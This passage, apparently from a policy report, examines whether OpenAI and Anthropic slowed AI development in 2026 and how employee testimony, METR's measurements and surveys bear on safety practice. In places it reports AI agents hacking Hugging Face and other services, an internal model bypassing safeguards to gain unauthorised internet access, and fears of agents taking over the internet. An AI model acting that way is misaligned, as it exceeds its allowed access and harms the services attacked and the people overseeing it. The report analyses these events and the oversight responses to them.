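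Delays to system cards would be the easiest of these to measure, since both dates are usually public. Testing time is harder because companies would first have to agree on which period to count. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for one day before wide internal use, but then had at least five weeks to study it before giving it to partners. The test would look long if measured up to outside release, but would be recorded as one day if measured up to when staff began relying on the model.

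## Whether the companies have slowed development

Anthropic gave testers more time by holding back Mythos Preview, but this did not necessarily delay its next model. To slow development, a company has to start training later, train less, or use its newest models less to build their successors. Company leaders discussed slowing development throughout the second half of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic each did so to some extent.

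### Conditional support in June

In June, both companies' support for slowing down depended on others acting too. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would only change who leads the field. OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development, The Decoder reported. In the same post, Sam Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff might do a significant fraction of its research. OpenAI gave up nothing by supporting a body that did not yet exist, so its statement is little evidence of what the company would sacrifice to slow development.

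In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers went a little further, writing in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei took the phrase he used in September from this letter.

### What OpenAI interrupted

On August 7, before its leaders joined the September calls for a slowdown, OpenAI said it would slow work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, which the company did not name. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had voluntarily shared its plans with the White House.

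OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the interruption to the July attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The interruption mostly affected *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

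OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

The new monitoring may be a greater burden on OpenAI than the two-week pause was. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, and it will need that extra computing power for as long as the policy lasts.

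It is less clear how long OpenAI slowed down. Its August statement confirms only two weeks and gives no end date for the hold on its largest run. Citing a later OpenAI essay, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that there was a delay in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. That may have been a separate interruption or a continuation of the one that began in the summer. OpenAI eventually announced Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The company was selling an updated version by November, so the wait for Astra lasted a few months at most.

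This is good evidence that a company can stop valuable work while its rivals continue. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development at the critical level, and that written threshold may have contributed to the decision. But OpenAI had also just lost control of its own agents, and even a company with no interest in slowing development would want to fix its containment before resuming work. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

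### September 12

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of September 12. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed soon after. That evening, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

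Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, known as *recursive self-improvement*, and that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

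He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time is more useful now. He thought even one or two more years before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

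His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman called that step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, Huamani and Chan reported. He had also just told *Fortune* that OpenAI would delay its share offering. But letting evaluators watch a company's work doesn't slow that work. In September, the four leaders agreed on a direction, but not on a speed, a date or a way to measure progress.

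### The autumn releases

Companies kept releasing new models. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, reported in "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026) that Google's November 18 release was its fourth in seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, the same month.

These releases show that the companies were still competing for customers, but they are a poor measure of the pace of development. A model that goes on sale in October may have finished most of its training before the September essay. A company can also release the same amount of progress as one large update or four small ones. Finding out whether development is speeding up requires measuring how fast the models improve, including unreleased ones.

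### METR's measurement

METR made such a measurement at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

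The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on *well-specified tasks*, which have a clear goal and a way to check the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Models may be improving more slowly at work that calls for judgement.

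METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

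METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The pace could therefore have risen without Anthropic's leaders deciding to hurry. Each better model speeds up work on the next, so a company that wants to keep a steady pace has to hold back some of its work.

The effect on researchers may be much larger than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means they are improving three times as fast as before.

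Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. In her model, output rises with the square root of labour, so finding improvements three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Because new ideas also get harder to find, she estimates a speed-up of about ten for researchers' work, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. Her figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two inputs matter equally. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a speed-up of about 12. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

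### What Anthropic had said about its own pace

METR's assessment also covered Anthropic's August risk report, which had said the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. METR had said that the company's mid-July models were plausibly already past that threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that it "has already been crossed".

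On November 10, eight days after warning investors that it might soon meet the threshold, Anthropic said in another amended filing that it had met it, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so it allowed this reasoning. The reasoning also meant that Anthropic did not have to say its August statement had been wrong.

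Anthropic's redactions keep the public from checking much of this. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published figures. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR's findings show that Anthropic was still moving at a speed its chief executive, Amodei, considered dangerous in the weeks after his September essay. They don't show that the company broke a promise to slow down, because they cover the year to October 2026, most of which came before the essay, and Amodei had given the acceleration as a reason for writing it.

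### What Anthropic held back in November

In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced two steps that directly affect development. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable. According to Lotz, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new advanced models.

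Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a federal law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider limit on the pace of the most capable models. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that the law's proposed waiting period is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is at most a quarter as long.

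The same day, Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each increase. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is fair to the limits, since they would rise over time, but harsh on the demand for safeguards.

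The table sets out the interruptions that the two companies announced.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller training runs and tests |
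| OpenAI | Astra's development and release | A few months at most | Astra work on more secure systems |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Work on existing models |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on capabilities | 14 days | The same research with older models |

### How much difference the delays make

A generous estimate of Anthropic's delay assumes that all progress stops for six weeks. If the company keeps to METR's doubled pace for the remaining 46 weeks of the year, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, so it would still be moving about 77% faster than before. The delay probably has a smaller effect, since Anthropic can improve existing models while it waits to train a new one.

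The 14-day wait delays research even less, because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new model lets them do in 10 days what took 12 with the old one. Waiting 14 days would then set them back by a little over two days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would set them back by 10 to 15. The delays would be longer if each new model were a much larger improvement than the last.

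Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier taken Amodei's plan to mean slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after the second essay he revised the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

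The wait may be more useful as a precedent than for how much it slows development now, because lengthening it later would be easier than introducing it was. It restricts internal deployment, which safety rules have often not covered. If Cotra is right that AI has multiplied researchers' labour about tenfold, limiting the use of new models in research also slows development more directly than delaying their training. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and "a first small step".

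### Restraint, self-interest or a cheap gesture

On September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

Anthropic has since delayed its next model, and OpenAI had already interrupted training in August, so the charge is weaker by Sacks's own test. It could still be true, because a company that hoped to shape a valuable law might accept a six-week delay in order to be believed.

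The content of the proposed rules is better evidence. Regulatory capture usually burdens newcomers more than the firms that ask for it. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would instead bind whichever company was ahead while the others caught up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the regulations. A firm seeking shelter from the law would be unlikely to ask for either. But rich companies can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators, and Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's draft bill also counts against the company.

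Self-interest could also take the less cynical form of trying to avoid stricter regulation. Berkowitz points out that the September agreement came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were calling for action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company facing that prospect has good reason to support moderate rules, whether or not it believes its own warnings.

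The delays may have cost little money. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh, although they had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before. Investors evidently didn't expect a serious loss, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell why. The shares may have been recovering anyway, or investors may have liked the prospect of rules for everyone. OpenAI, however, reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its monitoring will keep using computing power that could have served customers.

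Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed these decisions closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. He also sees a contradiction in Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others will copy its safety practices, because its lead gives them a reason to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

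If the companies sincerely want to slow down but competition prevents them, we would expect them to do a little alone and offer to do much more together. Anthropic's position roughly fits this, since it will wait 14 days by itself and proposes 60 to 90 for everyone. But a company that only wanted to appear willing might choose the same numbers. A promise to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google did so would distinguish between the two explanations, because it would commit Anthropic to a much longer delay if its rivals accepted.

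On present evidence, the companies' restraint seems more likely to be sincere but limited than purely strategic. Both stopped work they wanted to do, and Anthropic let in evaluators who then criticised its public statements. But both have so far accepted delays of only weeks or a few months, and neither has shown that it would give up its competitive position.

### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers would catch up. Sacks and other technology investors made this argument on September 12, and Berkowitz found no comparable change in attitude in China. Amodei accepts part of the objection. He wrote that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

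This limits pacing but does not rule it out. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals and slow to half their rivals' speed. They would lose half a month of their lead every month, so they could continue for a year before their rivals caught up. With a two-month lead, they could continue for only four months. The dispute is therefore partly about the size of the lead and partly about how much of it a country should be willing to give up for safety.

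In response, Amodei proposes widening the American lead over China with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills that he wants Congress to pass for this purpose. A larger lead would allow more time, but it could also convince China that talk of pacing is a way to keep it behind, which would make an agreement harder to reach. American companies might also use the extra time to stay further ahead.

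Amodei also proposes negotiating with China, starting with the easiest agreements. Huamani and Chan report that he thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage.

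The comparison has a weakness, because a few extra missiles seldom changed the balance between two large arsenals, whereas a small lead in self-improving AI might grow quickly. The United States and China have taken one modest step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't slow development, but exchanging information about accidents may help the two governments agree on how to prevent them.

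### Why rivals can't simply agree

Competition (antitrust) law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit output or delay products. Such agreements normally hurt customers, who wait longer and have less choice. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company defending an ordinary cartel could describe its benefits to members in much the same way. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

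Altman answered that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything a company decides alone. OpenAI needed no permission to stop its training in August, and Anthropic needed none to adopt its 14-day wait. Companies can also publish what they have done and hope that others follow. Antitrust law becomes an obstacle when each company will slow down only if the others promise to do the same.

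A government can remove this obstacle by setting the limit itself. If a statute requires every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies don't need to make an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law, though regulators would then have to stop companies from using them to fix prices or exclude newcomers. OpenAI's November essay credits competition with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, and a badly written exemption could undermine both.

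Coordinating a slowdown is as difficult politically as legally. Huamani and Chan list President Trump's resistance among the main obstacles, along with profit and foreign competition. The White House has nevertheless supported part of Amodei's plan. He reports that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence calls for industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for resident evaluators.

### How anyone would know

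An agreement to slow down does little good if a company can break it in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, two firms that would both prefer to stop can do so safely only if each notices quickly when the other carries on. Because of this risk of secret violations, Amodei puts evaluators first in his plan and calls them the key to verifying any commitment about the pace of development. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks.

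METR's work at Anthropic shows that the method can give outsiders information they would otherwise lack. METR measured the progress of unreleased models and found that a public statement had understated the company's speed. But METR needed eleven weeks, and its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3. A company could secretly exceed a speed limit by 20% and easily stay within that margin of error. Because of Anthropic's redactions, OpenAI or Google would also have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence.

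Limits on when a company may train or use a model are easier to check than limits on how capable the model may be. An evaluator with access to a company's records could find out when a pre-training run began, or whether researchers had used a new model within 14 days of its training. Checking a capability limit requires a measure of capability, and the existing measures are becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

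According to Downes, OpenAI has pointed to *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a possible measure. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little computation, which suits a rule that rivals must be able to check. But post-training can make a model much better at long, difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while building far more capable agents.

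No company has offered China the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors in its leading laboratories. For now, agreements among American developers look easier to enforce than agreements between the two countries. Rules about dates and uses also look easier to enforce than rules about intelligence.

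## What employees and surveyed experts report

Until outside evaluators work inside every frontier AI developer, much of what the public learns about these companies will come from employees, often departing ones. Their warnings tend to mix observed facts (a skipped test, a refused request for resources), judgments of a company's culture, and forecasts of catastrophe. Only the observed facts directly support the claim that safety practice has weakened. Judgments of culture depend partly on what the employee had hoped for, and a forecast of catastrophe could prove correct even if the company follows all its own rules.

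### Departures from 2024 to early 2026

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team working on controlling AI far more capable than people (the superalignment team), resigned in May 2024. His best-known remark was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares this remark with later warnings. The remark is a judgment about OpenAI's culture, but Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which he was in a good position to know.

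Leike's complaint can be checked against OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never came close to providing it. Altman replied to Leike's posts, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. This is some of the strongest testimony that safety work lost out to products, though it concerns one team, and Leike did not attribute the problem to pressure from a rival.

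The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so they didn't help the signers, who feared risks that weren't yet illegal. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The signers knew their own contracts, so the letter is good evidence of what employees could say, but not of how the companies tested their models.

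Employees who left later disclosed few facts they had observed. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. American Bazaar reported that he had told colleagues the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. In a single week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that they shared ethical concerns, though their exact reasons varied. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted by Gizmodo. That sentence does not specify the pressures or any decision they changed.

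### A warning without an incident

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in a series of posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften their language in the press (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*).

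Coxon thinks the safety work at both companies is inadequate for the pressure they are under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not call it fake. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The most widely read warning of the year therefore contains no claim that Anthropic's safety practice had worsened.

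His seeing no compromise is only weak evidence that there was none. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, but paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it little more than two. He also worked on training models, so he had fewer chances than a tester to notice a shortened test.

His most specific claim about competition came in a question-and-answer session a week later. According to a *Business Insider* story relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Coxon said that Anthropic had largely provoked the latest race towards self-improving AI because its leaders thought the race was inevitable. He said OpenAI then had to drop projects such as Sora, its video generator. If he is right, Anthropic's speed changed how OpenAI used its resources, which supports the claim that competition strengthens the incentive to hurry. But Sora was a product, not a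 safety programme, and OpenAI could have had other reasons to drop it.

### The colleagues who stayed

Several people still at the two companies agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said they also thought the companies should slow down, paddo reports.

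The table separates the main statements by kind.

| Speaker | Observed fact | Judgment of culture or motive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, formerly OpenAI | His team struggled to get computing power | Safety came second to products | None in the remarks above |
| Coxon, formerly Anthropic and OpenAI | He saw no compromise of safety at Anthropic | Neither company acts responsibly | Racing will lead companies to cut corners |
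| Hubinger, Anthropic | The company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Anthropic is trying its best | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade |
| Marks, Anthropic | Researchers can only nudge AI towards better behaviour | Commercial pressure and fear of rivals keep companies building | AI could cause human extinction |

Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is credible because producing one is close to his job and because the admission embarrasses his employer. But it isn't evidence that safety effort has declined, since Anthropic could have doubled its safety staff and still have no plan. Marks's statement is more direct evidence about competition, but it only explains why companies keep building AI, not why any of them would drop a safety test.

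The people who stayed disagreed with Coxon mostly about how to respond. Hubinger's view that Anthropic is trying its best is hard to reconcile with the charge that it isn't acting responsibly. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei's plan let training continue. Amodei also repeated Anthropic's argument against slowing down alone. Paddo concluded on September 13 that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing". That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic has since given METR's staff deep access and delayed its next model.

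Other employees have defended their company's practice. Johannes Heidecke said in 2025 that OpenAI balanced speed and thoroughness well. The companies' official replies to Coxon were less informative. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said shortly before the resignation that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

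Nolan describes a more substantial reply from executives at both companies, who have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. On this view, more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, though they can do more damage when they don't. Even if this is how models behave, the charge that racing leaves people too little time to check them could still be true.

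### What more than 1,100 employees signed

The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared in July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. It had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Nolan reports that the number later passed 1,300. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Leike and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates what the signers requested. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could sign because they wanted to slow down immediately or to be able to slow down if trouble arose. In a comment beside the text, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman,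 chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

The signers also stated that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Some of them set their companies' strategy, so they know this pressure firsthand, but executives also benefit from citing it because it shifts responsibility from the company to its circumstances. Ordinary researchers have less to gain from that excuse, and many of them signed too. However, the joint statement does not report any instance of a company skipping a safety test or refusing resources for safety work.

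The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If 15,000 employees had seen the letter (an invented figure), the 1,171 who signed would be about 8% of them. The other 92% might have disagreed with it, worried about their careers or not found time to sign.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Non-disparagement agreements have kept some critics quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and released most former employees from such terms. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, it said it was removing them and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.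 Before these changes, former employees' silence was very poor evidence that they were satisfied.

Share ownership can bias testimony in either direction. An employee whose savings depend on a company's value has a reason not to damage it, but cynics suspect that talk of dangerous power raises the valuation. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly. His choice is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

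Career interests can also influence what former employees say, since those who join a rival may benefit from their old employer's bad reputation. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI before the move became public.

Anthropic has long attracted recruits who worry about AI risk, so its staff's high level of fear partly reflects whom it hired. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees may be more concerned because they know more about the danger, or because they joined when the company was small and hired mainly people who already feared it.

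Departures can skew what both former and current employees report. In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees, 100 think the firm is careless. In one year, 20 of these critics and 90 of their contented colleagues leave. Four of the critics post public warnings, and nobody posts to say that the testing was fine. Every public statement from a former employee is then critical, although only 10% of the staff thought the firm careless. Critics now make up 9% of the remaining 890 employees, so a journalist who interviewed only current staff would get a slightly more favorable picture than before the departures.

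A confidential survey could avoid much of this bias by asking a company's whole staff about facts, such as whether they had shortened a test to meet a release date. Someone outside the company would have to run the survey and publish the response rate. Anthropic's survey instead asked 16 employees about a model's abilities.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. Developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and may not use contracts to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Sayidali and colleagues object that the danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

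*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the law's protection to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pre-training researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and the law's AI provisions don't protect a post on X in any case.

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both proposals were still pending in late August.

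Even with a good law, outsiders can be unable to tell whether a dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Nobody outside the company can rule it out either, and other employees may decide for themselves how risky it is to object.

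### What 272 experts said about competition

Surveys reach people who hold no shares in an AI developer and have signed no contract with one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three.

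One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined for the experts as AI developers or "state-like actors" racing to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

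The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the four risks with the highest average severity. "Business as usual" means that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" means that they make cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
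| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts ranked competition among the most serious risks, but thought sensible measures could more than halve the chance of it causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues described those measures only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different ones. The scenario may also assume away part of the problem, because rivals who all try to reduce risk have already stopped racing to some extent.

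The 16.6% includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, such as a financial loss of just over $100 billion with no deaths, so it can't be compared with Hubinger's 10%. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for disasters on the scale of 800 million deaths.

The wording limits what the result can show about safety practice. The definition already includes the claim that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, and the experts rated how much harm would follow. An expert who doubted that companies were cutting safety work could express this only by giving a low rating. The definition also covers races between states, so the answers don't isolate the effect of commercial pressure.

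Selection also affects the panel. Of the 826 invited people whose responses researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Others nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. People who study AI races may understand the danger better than their colleagues, or may have chosen the subject because it already alarmed them.

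### When experts share the same evidence

The average of many opinions is more reliable than one opinion if people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It is much less useful if they all rely on the same news stories and papers. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

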